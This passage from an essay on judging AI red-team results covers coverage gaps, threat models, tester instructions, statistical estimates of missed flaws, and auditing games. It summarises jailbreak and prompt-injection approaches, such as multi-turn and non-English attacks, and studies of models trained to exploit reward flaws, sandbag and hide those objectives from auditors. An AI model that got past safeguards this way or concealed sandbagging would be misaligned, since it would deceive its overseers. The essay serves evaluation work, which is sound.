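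A list of techniques is much less informative than notes explaining why the tester chose them. "We applied 14 attack methods over 300 hours" could describe excellent work or 14 versions of one idea. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each carefully tuned to the defence, to a long one of near-duplicates. The second tester's notes on the tutor would show why she suspected the filter, what she expected harmless text to reveal, and why she then moved to longer conversations. A reader can judge whether each result supported the next step. The notes would also show if she had spent four days rewording the same request even though the filter blocked every version.

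A good report also relates its attacks to the ones that broke similar systems. SABRE's designers compared it with ME-Net, an earlier defence that also processed images before classifying them. Other researchers had broken ME-Net two months after its publication. According to Carlini, SABRE's designers knew this, but neither mentioned it nor tried a similar attack. A red team testing a chatbot's filter today should consider UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. That attack is hard to reproduce, so a small team may have good reason to leave it out, but the report should say that it was left out.

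One objection is that this rewards good storytelling. Testers can invent sensible reasoning after the fact, or have a language model write it for them, while gifted testers may work by instinct and keep terrible notes. SABRE shows that a confident account can mislead. Its designers wrote that it was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but Carlini found that they had never tried an adaptive attack. They had used a standard package of attacks and assumed that it counted as adaptive. He learned this from their code and by writing to them, and could not have learned it from the paper alone.

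The objection is a good reason to give polished explanations little weight unless someone can check them. Time-stamped logs are harder to invent than a summary, particularly if an outsider chooses which days to inspect. Testers can also write down what they expect before each major attempt, so that readers can see which predictions failed. These records don't prove that the testers were clever, and finding a hole that the company had secretly planted in the filter is better evidence of skill than any account of their reasoning.

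## Which flaws the exercise was set up to find

Even a good attack on one kind of harm is no evidence about the others. The tester who suspected that the chemistry tutor's filter missed harm spread over several messages built a good attack to find out. Whether or not it worked, the attack couldn't show whether the tutor would encourage a despairing student to hurt himself or give one student's messages to another.

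Coverage is the share of relevant harms, attack types and deployment settings that an exercise examined. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the aim as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Coverage is separate from effort and from the quality of the methods. Testers have almost no chance of finding a flaw that lies outside everything they examined, however long and well they worked.

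### What there is to cover

The team that spent five weeks testing the tutor worked carefully but left a lot out. The table fills in some details of the scope of the team's work.

| | What the team examined | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Help with making a poison | Explosives, self-harm, leaks of private data |
| Attackers | An untrained adult with a paid account | A chemistry graduate, a thief with a copy of the model, an honest student |
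| Attack types | Disguised requests | Instructions hidden in a document the student uploads |
| Languages and media | English text | Hindi, photographs, speech |
| Deployment settings | The company's own app | The version that schools build into their websites |

With four options in each row, there are 1,024 combinations, and a team with 100 hours would have less than six minutes for each. Every team has to choose which combinations to test, and leaving some out isn't a fault if the report names them. A precise percentage for coverage is less useful than it looks, because nobody has a complete list of harms or attacks to divide by. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that the space of possible attacks is "kind of a moving target".

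Automated attackers can have poor coverage and still achieve a high success rate. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read), describes a tool with seven strategies, two of which supplied about 80 percent of the examples that guided its attacks. It also reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, narrowed to a few similar strategies when it trained against a single defender. The paper recommends reporting coverage beside the attack success rate. Otherwise, a team whose program finds one trick and repeats it 10,000 times may seem to have searched widely.

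People also narrow the search. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only with single messages, so they would have missed the flaw in the tutor's filter. Most of the 22 were academics and only three came from industry, so company teams may do better.

Language can matter as much as the type of attack. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent 75 harmful requests from a standard collection to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None drew an unsafe answer in English, but machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9 percent). A team that tested only in English would have reported no unsafe answers. The size of the gap is uncertain, since a small classifier graded the answers and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The 375 attempts were also the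 same 75 requests in five languages, but the statistical test treated them as independent.

Stronger systems may be less sensitive to the language of a request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards, models that check each step an AI agent wants to take, and translated only the user's request. When the request was in Amharic, the share of unsafe steps that one small guard caught fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the leading models' error rates shifted by at most about one point. But the study tested only one of the three leading models in Amharic and Swahili, the rarest languages in the test, and that model gave the same verdicts even when the researchers withheld the request. The study also tested how models judge an agent's actions, so it doesn't show that a leading chatbot will refuse a harmful request in Amharic.

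### How the threat model limits what testers can find

CSET compares a threat model to the instructions a bank gives when it hires people to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the testers lockpicks and rope, but if it worries more about con artists, it gives them personnel files, and lockpicks would only make the staff suspicious. If the testers fail to break in with lockpicks and rope, the bank still doesn't know whether an employee would open the vault for a persuasive stranger.

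Red-teaming software has similar built-in limits. CSET reviewed 23 resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a target. The kinds of input a tool accepts, the prompts it comes with and the way it automates attacks all reflect its makers' idea of the threat. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, runs a fixed set of tests centred on prompt injection. Such tools process many prompts quickly, but they may miss flaws that appear only over several turns, and they don't include new attacks until a developer adds them. Inspect, made by UK AISI, is more flexible, but testers have to supply their own prompts and code. A team that can't program may therefore have to accept the toolmaker's threat model.

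Even a tool that works well can mislead readers about flaws it doesn't test for. In CSET's example of the office assistant, the tool simulates an outsider who plants instructions. Suppose the company uses it, repairs every weakness it finds and sees the attack success rate fall from 30 percent to zero. The company has made real progress against planted instructions, but the result is no evidence about whether the assistant would delete a database after a vague request from an honest employee, because the tool never tests such requests.

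Some threat models have no attacker. CSET describes a chatbot that gives false legal advice to an ordinary user, who then relies on it in court and faces a fine. A collection of jailbreaks wouldn't expose this flaw, because the user doesn't need to get past any safeguard.

Testers often take their list of harms from someone else. Ten of the practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study reused existing sets of attack prompts and generally accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, but the dataset would still miss any harm the taxonomy left out.

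Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model is written for and the people who use the system, and argues that searching a fixed list harder can't reveal that the list is incomplete. Cryptographers had this problem in the early 1990s. They had concentrated on the mathematics of their systems, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that thieves had exploited faulty software, careless installation and human procedures, and had almost never broken the mathematics. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

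Gaikwad concludes that automated attackers can't close the gap and that developers need evaluators from other backgrounds. Automated attackers that only refine attacks on listed harms can't close it. But a language model asked to suggest missing harms could well add some, though it would probably do worst with harms that people have rarely written about. Developers can also learn from incidents after release, but Gaikwad points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they are likely to miss some of the same harms.

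### What changes when the instructions change

Testers usually learn what to look for from written instructions. In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers, and identified 13 ways these instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm. Another four concern the testers' expertise, role and incentives, and whether they work at the same time. The other five are the target and how testers reach it, the permitted actions, the limits on time or queries, how success is judged, and the required format for results.

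Instructions to testers ranged from one line to more than 500 words. One set told people only to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm may therefore ask testers to do almost entirely different things.

The researchers then tested whether such differences affect results. They took real instructions from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each of the five for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least specific version named only the domain, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison.

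The attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five open models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Removing failed responses left 20,812 results.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity: domain only / subdomain / one named harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
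| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The rise at the highest level of specificity came entirely from psychological harm, where success rates at the three levels were 20.7, 16.0 and 22.7 percent. For physical harm, success fell steadily from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. On one heavily guarded model, GLM-5.2, it fell from 13.9 to 5.1 percent once the instructions named loss of life, probably because explicit requests triggered refusals.

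The success rate counts mild and severe harms alike, so it can't show whether vague instructions find more serious flaws. Some of the prompts that came from vague instructions were hardly attacks, such as an opening request to explain climate change. The instructions also differed in subject as well as specificity. The middle level of autonomy harm was misuse of intellectual property, which is a different topic from a chatbot taking over someone's decisions.

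Examples made the largest difference in the table, and length had the strongest statistical association with success. The researchers suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge and long ones give it more material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. But they didn't vary these properties separately. Only two of the five original texts had examples and only two defined harm, so something else about those texts could explain the differences.

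### The same test with a frontier model

Feffer and colleagues repeated the study with an unnamed leading commercial model. When they added it as a sixth target, the effects of all four properties in the combined results were still in the same direction. On the commercial model alone, length had no clear effect (p = 0.33), and the effects of specificity and examples were only just statistically significant.

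The commercial model was also a more successful attacker than GLM-4.7-Flash. When it was the attacker, specificity and length still mattered, but the effects of examples and definitions were no longer significant in the original analysis. They became significant again when the researchers stopped adjusting for other differences between the five source texts. The researchers had a reason to drop this adjustment, since it overlaps with examples and definitions. But the overlap also means that five texts are too few to separate the effect of examples from everything else about the texts that contain them. The result for specificity is more reliable because the researchers varied specificity deliberately and its effect held up each time.

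The replication also makes instructions seem less important relative to the choice of target model. Among the five open models, changing the type of harm mattered nearly as much as changing the model. With the commercial model included, a typical change of model shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 5.7, up from about 1.31. Different instructions could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models, but they are much less likely to make a weakly guarded model look as strong as a well-guarded one.

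### What simulated attackers show about people

Simulation makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the wording of the instructions, because a model can start afresh with each of the 45 versions. This would be very hard to do with people, who differ in skill, learn as they test, get tired and talk to each other. The study is also direct evidence for red teams that use models as attackers, although their models and methods may differ from the ones it tested.

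It is weaker evidence about human testers, even though all five source texts were written for people. An experienced tester who finds the instructions too narrow may ignore them or ask the organiser what they mean. People also respond to pay and curiosity, which the study didn't vary. Some effects may also be specific to language models. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off the attacker's reasoning because it otherwise refused to take part. A professional tester is unlikely to refuse just because the instructions name a poison.

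There is still good reason to expect some effect on people. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that presenting the same problem differently can change people's decisions, and other experiments show that telling people to "be creative" can help them produce ideas, depending on the task. These experiments don't measure the size of the effect in a red-team exercise. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants.

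### Whether coverage is designed or discovered

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". If testers find few harms in some domain, their instructions may be as much the reason as the model is. An exercise can't show that a harm is absent if nobody was asked to look for it.

The second half of that claim is hard to dispute. The experiment supports the broader conclusion only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms they exposed. An instruction could raise the success rate by leading every attack to the same weakness. The researchers give examples of different instructions producing different kinds of attack, but they chose these as illustrations and didn't count how often this happened.

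Testers sometimes find flaws that nobody asked them to look for, such as the implementation error in Anthropic's bounty exercise. The exercise's scope still determined whether that discovery counted.

Open-ended work makes such discoveries more likely. One practitioner in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study collected online discussions in which users described trying to "tame" a chatbot, and only afterwards sorted what they had done into six types of risk. Another fixed 22 categories before testing began. Fixed categories make it easier to check that the team examined each one, but they may leave no place for an unexpected harm. Categories drawn up afterwards can include it, but deciding what belongs where is more subjective. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues for public exercises on the related ground that in-house teams tend to favour the developer's categories over ones that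 users might suggest.

Giving testers freedom doesn't guarantee variety, so the organisers have to encourage it. The tutor's company could reserve one of the five weeks for anything the testers consider harmful, pay for findings outside the original list, and invite some students to take part. The developer still designs the coverage, as Feffer and colleagues argue, but it can leave room for unexpected findings. If the testers found nothing in the open week, the result would be hard to interpret, because nobody could say exactly what they had ruled out. Even with a fixed list, testers miss flaws, and estimating how many is a separate problem.

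### The tested version and the versions people use

One product name often covers several systems. Suppose the company offers the tutor in its own app with the filter on, but lets universities switch the filter off for advanced courses. A red team that attacks only the app may find nothing, and its report could badly mislead a university that has switched the filter off. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model.

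A jailbreak that gets past both the tutor's training and its filter will very probably work when the filter is off. A null result with the filter on doesn't show that the tutor would resist attacks without it, because the filter may have stopped every attack. If the company can afford only one thorough test of its safeguards, a null result on the university version would support more conclusions than one on the app. But the app may have features that the university version lacks, such as photo uploads, and each can introduce its own flaw.

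Differences between versions also affect users who aren't attacking anything. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok an account from someone injured in a fight. When the researchers typed it into the ordinary apps, every model advised medical care in all 30 runs. In the apps' voice modes, this fell to 25 runs each for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. Through the interface developers use to build their own products, all four advised medical care every time, but none asked whether the user was safe. In the apps, Claude asked in more than two-thirds of the runs.

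That study used a single story, and the apps and the developer interface ran different versions of the models, so it can't show that the interface caused the differences. The cause matters less to a reader of a red-team report, because either way, someone who tested "GPT" by typing into the app would have had a poor idea of what callers hear or what another company's product does.

Testing every version from scratch would be expensive, and many versions differ only in trivial ways. The tutor's team could test one version thoroughly, then rerun the most successful attacks on the others and write a few new attacks for whatever has changed. Before starting, the team should also check that it has the right version.

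## Estimating how many flaws were missed

Finding 25 flaws in the chemistry tutor is an excellent result if it has 30 and a poor one if it has 100. Nobody knows the total, but there are ways to estimate it. Two teams can count how many flaws they both found, a single team can track how often its successful attacks still reveal new flaws, or the company can plant flaws and count how many the testers find. Biologists and software engineers have long used such methods, but red-team exercises often violate their assumptions.

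### Two teams and the flaws they share

To estimate how many deer live in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If the second batch includes half of the marked deer, it probably includes about half of all the deer. Biologists call this capture-recapture.

The same reasoning works for flaws. Suppose two teams test the tutor without any contact and find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the others, its 15 flaws are half of a total of 30. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common, the estimated total is

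n₁ × n₂ / m

The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain. If they had only 3 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 3 = 100, and they would have found 32 of those, leaving 68. But that estimate is unstable, since 2 shared flaws would have made it 150 and 4 would have made it 75. Chapman's correction, which is common for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, giving 83 instead of 100.

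The formula assumes that the flaws stay the same between the two searches. If the company repairs everything the first team found before the second team starts, the two teams will find no flaws in common and the formula will give no answer. Someone must also be able to tell when both teams have found the same flaw. The second team must be no more likely to find the flaws the first team found than any others, which is rarely true.

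Suppose the tutor has 100 flaws, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. Each team finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 5 percent of the hard ones, or 20 flaws in all. On average the teams will have about 13 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. Together they have found about 27, so they would conclude that they had missed about 4 flaws when they had missed 73. This can happen even if the teams never talk to each other, as long as both read the same papers and try the same tricks. Two automated red teams that use the same language model as their attacker are likely to be even more alike.

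The estimate can also be too high. This will happen if the company asks one team to concentrate on Hindi and the other on uploaded photographs, because the teams will then have few findings in common.

### How well the estimates have worked

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. The researchers already knew how many defects the documents contained, such as 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine. The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, even the best version had a typical error of more than 27 percent. With four or five, versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of between 5 and 16 percent.

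*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports that estimates come out too low because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. An estimate from two similar red teams is therefore best read as a rough minimum. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) found that researchers had mostly evaluated the method and still needed experience of applying it.

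A recent test on AI agents shows how much it helps to have different kinds of searches. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from an agent's logs. In the main experiment, two logs of the agents' activity lost records during the same outages. The range estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of the agents' changes that remained at the end raised this to 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97 to 90 percent.

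The final record helped because its gaps had different causes from the gaps in the logs. The record missed changes that an agent later undid, while the logs missed whatever happened during an outage. For the same reason, a second team testing the tutor would probably be more useful if it studied the filter's code than if it wrote more prompts.

Theodoro also simulated logs that were somewhat more likely to lose the actions that the final record couldn't show. The estimate's 95 percent range then contained the true value only 19 percent of the time, and was barely wider than before. Readers can't detect this problem from the estimate, so they have to judge from the design of the two searches whether both were likely to miss the same things.

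### How much finders differ

One good tester may not be enough, because competent testers can find different flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked people to review code with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven, and experience did not guarantee accuracy.

Usability researchers have measured the same problem, which they call the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) gave four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions. Together the evaluators noted 93 different problems. Only 20 percent of these were noticed by all four evaluators, and 46 percent were noticed by just one. Leaving out one evaluator would have lost about 11 problems on average.

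*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found such differences among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, agreement between evaluators ranges from 5 to 65 percent. Some of this disagreement is about whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. A working jailbreak is less open to interpretation than an awkward menu, so red-teamers may agree more readily about what they have found. But they may well differ more in which flaws they find, because they choose their own attacks, whereas Jacobsen's evaluators all watched the same recordings.

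Even a single AI reviewer can report different problems when it reviews the same code again. Snyk (2026), a company that sells a security scanner, had Claude models review the same code five times with the same instructions. The models reported 161 distinct problems that were not on a reference list made with Snyk's scanner. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five repetitions and 22 appeared in all five. Problems that were on the list appeared much more consistently. Many of the inconsistent reports may be false alarms rather than flaws that the scanner missed.

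Repeating the review would not find every missed flaw. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the paper on these tests, reports that one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found every listed case of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database, but none of the listed cases of cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page acts in a user's name. These results show that five runs of one model may all miss the same type of flaw. They can't be used to judge which tool is better, because the scanner scores 100 percent on the list by definition.

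### New flaws and repeats

A team working alone can estimate how many flaws it has missed by tracking how often it finds the same ones again. If nearly every successful attack uses a flaw the team already knows, the team is probably running out of flaws that its methods can find.

Suppose the tutor's testers record 200 successes, and 12 of the flaws behind them appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will reveal a new flaw is 12/200, or 6 percent. To see why, imagine that one of the 200 successes, picked at random, had come last. For 12 of them, the flaw would have been new at that point, because no other success reveals it. The chance that the last success revealed a new flaw is therefore 6 percent, and the chance for the next one should be about the same. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who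 worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

At a 6 percent chance that each success reveals a new flaw, the team can expect to need about 17 more successes to find one. If only one attempt in 50 succeeds, that means about 830 attempts.

A related formula estimates how many flaws the team missed. It squares the number of flaws that appeared once and divides the result by twice the number that appeared twice. If 12 flaws appeared once and 6 appeared twice, the estimate is 144/12, or 12 missed flaws. If the team found 40 flaws in all, the estimated total is 52, of which the team found about 77 percent.

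*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these ideas to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. It compares the fuzzer to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. In its main example, a fuzzer called AFL spent a week on a widely used image-processing library, and the "species" were the different paths an input could take through the code.

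| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input reveals a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

On its own, the time since the last discovery would have made the search look closer to finished after 12 hours than after 24. That time fluctuates because it depends on a single event, while the Good-Turing estimate uses the whole record.

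The fuzzer never crashed the library, but the estimate was still useful because an undiscovered crash would have to lie on an undiscovered path. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't be higher than the chance that it finds a new path. A red team that finds no serious flaws could try the same approach by counting something more common, such as the different ways the tutor's filter lets harmless fragments through. This would put an upper limit on the chance of finding a serious flaw only if such a flaw would also add a new entry to the count.

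The estimate that the fuzzer had found 97.9 percent of paths after a day was too high. It implies a total of about 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the true share after a day was at most about 94 percent. An error of this size is small for a fuzzer, but for a red team it could mean several more missed flaws.

### Searches that learn

The Good-Turing estimate works best when each attempt resembles a random draw from the same pool, which isn't true of a red team that learns from its failures. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines fuzzers that also learn as they go. The chance that such a fuzzer will find a given error rises over time, so the standard estimates of remaining risk are much too low. An engineer who trusts them may stop a search that should run many times longer. Red-teamers probably adapt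 more than fuzzers do, which is a reason not to treat the tutor's 6 percent as a ceiling.

Other errors push the estimate up. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a hypothetical program in which the hundredth test opens up a long section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen exactly once. There are 3, so the estimate is 3 percent. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the original method's. If one success against the tutor exposes several flaws, the tutor's testers should likewise count that success only once.

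False alarms can also inflate the estimate because they may appear only once, as many of the extra reports in Snyk's test did. Repeating the same attack lowers it. If a tester reruns the team's favourite jailbreak 800 times, the estimate falls from 12/200 (6 percent) to 12/1,000 (1.2 percent), even though the team has learned nothing new about the tutor.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust estimates of the total. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods can be unstable and often overestimate how much code a fuzzer can reach, while other evaluations have found that they tend to underestimate it.

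### Why a flat curve can mislead

Many teams judge their progress more simply, by plotting the number of different flaws they have found against time. This discovery curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. A team that finds 14 flaws in the first week, then 7, 3, 1 and 0 new ones in the next four weeks, would naturally conclude that few remain.

The curve may flatten because the testers are tired. If they made 2,000 attempts in the first week and 300 in the last, it would flatten even if the tutor had plenty of flaws left. Plotting flaws against attempts instead of weeks would reveal the drop in attempts, but not whether the testers had stopped thinking hard about each one.

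The team may also have exhausted only one method, such as rewording requests. The flat curve would then be no evidence about flaws in how the tutor handles photographs. Böhme notes the same limit for fuzzers, whose statistics cover only the inputs that a particular fuzzer can generate. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.

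Language models that search for flaws can stop while many remain. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models code files containing one to nine vulnerabilities. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91 percent of the vulnerabilities in C files with one, but 39 percent in C files with nine. Across programming languages, models typically reported three or four of the nine. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, describes the same tendency using a collection of 20,000 files. The models in the 2025 test are now old, and newer ones may search for longer, but a team that relies on an automated searcher should check whether it keeps looking after its first few finds.

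The easiest way to check whether a flat discovery curve means few flaws remain is to bring in a new tester who uses a different method. A day of that tester's work will usually reveal more about what is left than another week from the same team.

### Planting flaws on purpose

The company can measure the testers' performance directly by planting flaws in the tutor. Software engineers call this error seeding, and Briand and colleagues credit the idea to Mills, who proposed it at IBM in 1972.

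Suppose the company plants 20 flaws, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 that nobody planted. They found 75 percent of the planted flaws. If they also found 75 percent of the unplanted ones, there were 40 unplanted flaws and the testers missed 10.

Unlike comparing two teams' findings, planting flaws works even when the testers find no natural flaws. If they find 15 of 20 planted flaws, their estimated probability of detecting flaws of that kind is 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 53 to 89 percent. Planting only a few flaws is much less informative. If the testers find all five planted flaws, the true probability could plausibly be as low as 55 percent.

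The standard objection is that planted flaws are unlike natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and his co-authors, who hold that it is hard to plant errors like those programmers make by accident, and that planted errors are much easier to find. Testers who find 75 percent of the planted flaws may therefore have found only 40 percent of the natural ones. The 30 natural flaws they found would then be part of a total of 75, with 45 remaining instead of 10.

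### Auditing games

AI researchers use a form of error seeding called an auditing game. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if the teams were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 30 to 95 percent.

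The game also had no harmless decoys, so it couldn't show how often auditors would accuse a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included decoys in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. The hidden behaviour was sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than the model can. Three or four builders prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. They gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

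The auditors, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could question the models, read transcripts and examine internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. They then caught the sandbagger they had missed but still misjudged three of the five models. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

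Without decoys, the second phase would have looked like a success. An auditor who flags every model as flawed will find every planted flaw, so the share of planted flaws found is informative only alongside the number of false alarms.

The auditors' success depended heavily on how well the builders had hidden the flaw. In an easier practice game, where the builders made little effort to hide the sandbagging, simple questioning mostly worked in 40 person-hours, although one sandbagger escaped.

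### What AuditBench adds

Human auditing games are expensive, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They prepared 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

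The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. It succeeded in 58 percent with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue.

The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on documents that described it, and in others by training them on sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of that training. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2 percent on models trained with conversations and the stronger concealment training. The 14 behaviours were the same in both cases, so a company could more than double its testers' apparent detection probability just by planting flaws in a different way.

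Success also varied with the behaviour and the tool. In ordinary conversation, the agent identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read conversations from an automated testing tool called Petri, it identified the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animals in only 37. It tended to rely on Petri's material and explore less on its own. The agent also sometimes misread the right evidence. Petri's summaries directly described how one model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

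An ordinary exercise would probably have lower success rates than these, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. But a stronger model might do better.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Flaws planted in a language model may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves compact traces inside it, which may make the behaviour easier to detect than one that emerges gradually in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues note that the people who built their sandbagging models were trying to defeat the auditors, so the sandbagging may have been harder to detect than any that arose by accident. But they warn that this planted sandbagging may have been easier to remove by training than sandbagging that a model reasons its way into.

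For the tutor, the company could restore flaws it has already repaired. These flaws arose naturally, but somebody once found them, so they are probably easier to find than the ones that remain. The company could also plant flaws at several levels of difficulty and report the results for each. If the testers miss the easy ones, a reader can conclude that the search was weak without judging how natural the flaws were. Finding the hard ones is good evidence of skill, but it supports a numerical estimate only as far as the planted flaws resemble the unknown ones.

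### When the missing flaw is the worst one

All these methods count a trivial flaw and a catastrophic one equally. If the tutor has 40 trivial flaws that each let one fragment through, plus one universal jailbreak, a team that finds only the 40 trivial flaws has found 98 percent of the flaws. But if the jailbreak could do as much harm as 1,000 fragments, the flaws the team found account for less than 4 percent of the possible harm.

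Testers can estimate severe flaws separately, but there are usually too few for the estimate to be reliable. If two teams both find the same severe flaw and no others, the capture-recapture estimate is 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, which suggests that none remain. But if there were four severe flaws, all equally easy to find, and each team found one, they would still find the same one a quarter of the time.

Evidence from usability testing is mildly reassuring, because severe problems were easier to find. In the study by Jacobsen and colleagues, all four evaluators noticed 41 percent of the severe problems, compared with 20 percent of all problems, but 22 percent of the severe ones were noticed by only one evaluator. Severe flaws may be harder for red teams to find, because a severe usability problem often leaves a user visibly stuck, while a severe jailbreak gives no sign until someone finds it. Developers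 also tend to fix the obvious dangers before testing begins, so the severe flaws that remain may be unusually well hidden.

A reader who cares mainly about catastrophe should give little weight to an overall figure such as "95 percent of flaws found". They can learn more from how hard the red team looked for the worst flaw and whether it found a similar one planted as a test.

### What counts as one flaw

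Every estimate so far depends on counting flaws, and there is no obvious way to count a language model's flaws. If one disguise gets the tutor to answer 34 of 40 harmful requests, the testers could call that 34 flaws or one. They could also count two different disguises as two flaws or one if both work because the filter ignores earlier messages.

The choice can completely change the result. The table applies the Good-Turing method to the tutor's 200 successes, with invented but plausible counts.

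| What the team counts as one flaw | Different flaws | Flaws seen once | Chance that the next success reveals a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exact prompt | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Each disguise | 40 | 12 | 6% |
| Each weakness in the safeguards | 5 | 0 | 0% |

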